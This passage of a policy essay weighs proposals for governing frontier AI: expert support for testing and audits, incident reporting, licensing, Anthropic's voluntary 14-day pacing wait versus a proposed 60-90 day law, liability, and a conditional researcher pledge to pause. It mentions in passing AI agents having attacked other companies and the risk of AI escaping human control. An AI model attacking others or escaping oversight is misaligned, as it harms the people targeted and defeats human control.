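Testing has some of the widest support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies developing artificial general intelligence should do. The 51 who replied rated their agreement with 50 statements. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit it, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to make it misbehave.

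The result is a useful baseline from before AI agents had attacked other companies, but it can't show how the whole industry felt, because the researchers chose the experts and 41 of them did not reply. It also concerns what companies *should* do, and an expert could agree that outside audits are a good idea without wanting a law that requires them or knowing how much they would cost.

Testing can also appeal to people who disagree about extinction. Das doubts that AI will escape human control but thinks there is a real risk that it will help someone make a biological weapon. Das and Hubinger could therefore both want companies to test models for dangerous knowledge, even though only Hubinger gives human extinction a high probability.

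The companies have been less consistent. Altman promised access for evaluators after OpenAI had tried, according to the New York legislator Alex Bores, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. An executive can sincerely support audits and still oppose a particular audit law, perhaps because it is badly written. But a company can withdraw voluntary access more easily, and it keeps more control over what evaluators see.

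Incident reporting is a smaller burden on a company than a limit on its work, and may be easier to agree on. Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents. When Axios asked in September, OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but was working on one. Even the US and Chinese governments seem to see some value in the idea, since Amodei's second essay mentions White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. The administration could take those steps without asking either country to slow AI development.

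Licensing would go further by requiring companies to get permission before developing or releasing a model. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, has asked for something close to it: a national law that makes companies test frontier models and lets the government "block the most advanced models" if they prove unsafe. The US administration objected to a pause, but it had already delayed individual models without such a law. By July it had held up Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages. Nolan reports that it did so with few rules and little transparency.

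The MIT study's experts also thought responsibility should lie with those who can act on it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their view is an argument against leaving safety to customers, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer licences, audits or limits on the speed of AI development.

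Limits on the pace of AI development are popular with people who would not have to slow down themselves. Most Americans favour slowing development, as do more than half of the researchers in the November 2026 survey. Corporate leaders strongly support oversight in general but want to spend less on safety than the public does. Most people in all these groups would not lose a product launch or a lead over a competitor if a frontier company had to wait.

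Anthropic has accepted a small limit of this kind. It will not use a new frontier model to help improve future models for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that once AI starts improving itself, it needs six more generations to reach a critical level of ability.

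| Wait per generation | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

Amodei hopes that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. In this example, the proposed law would come close to that, but Anthropic's voluntary wait would not. These totals are upper limits because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

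Competitive pressure could explain the gap between the two waiting periods, because a company loses less by slowing down when its rivals must do the same. A market leader's desire to restrict competitors could also explain it. The voluntary steps did not obviously hurt Anthropic, whose shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although share prices can move for many reasons.

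Amodei has also taken positions that could cost Anthropic more. In his second essay, he opposes any law that would weaken companies' existing liability for harm and says most state laws should be free to go further than federal ones. AI developers who can be sued even after following every rule have a reason to take precautions the rules don't mention, though supporting this liability costs Anthropic less than paying damages under it would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both of Amodei's positions but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

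A different kind of pledge could show how much employees are willing to give up. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that they promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier company make the same promise. That way, nobody would have to stop alone or leave their employer behind a rival that carried on. Until enough people had signed, an organiser would keep the names secret and publish only a running total for each unnamed company.

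Pledging to join a temporary stoppage would be much riskier for researchers than signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Some could lose their jobs, and those on work visas might then have 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. Chinese researchers could face worse than losing their jobs. A low number of pledges would therefore be hard to interpret. Researchers might refuse because they think the danger is small, doubt that a stoppage would reduce it, or can't afford to lose their salary.
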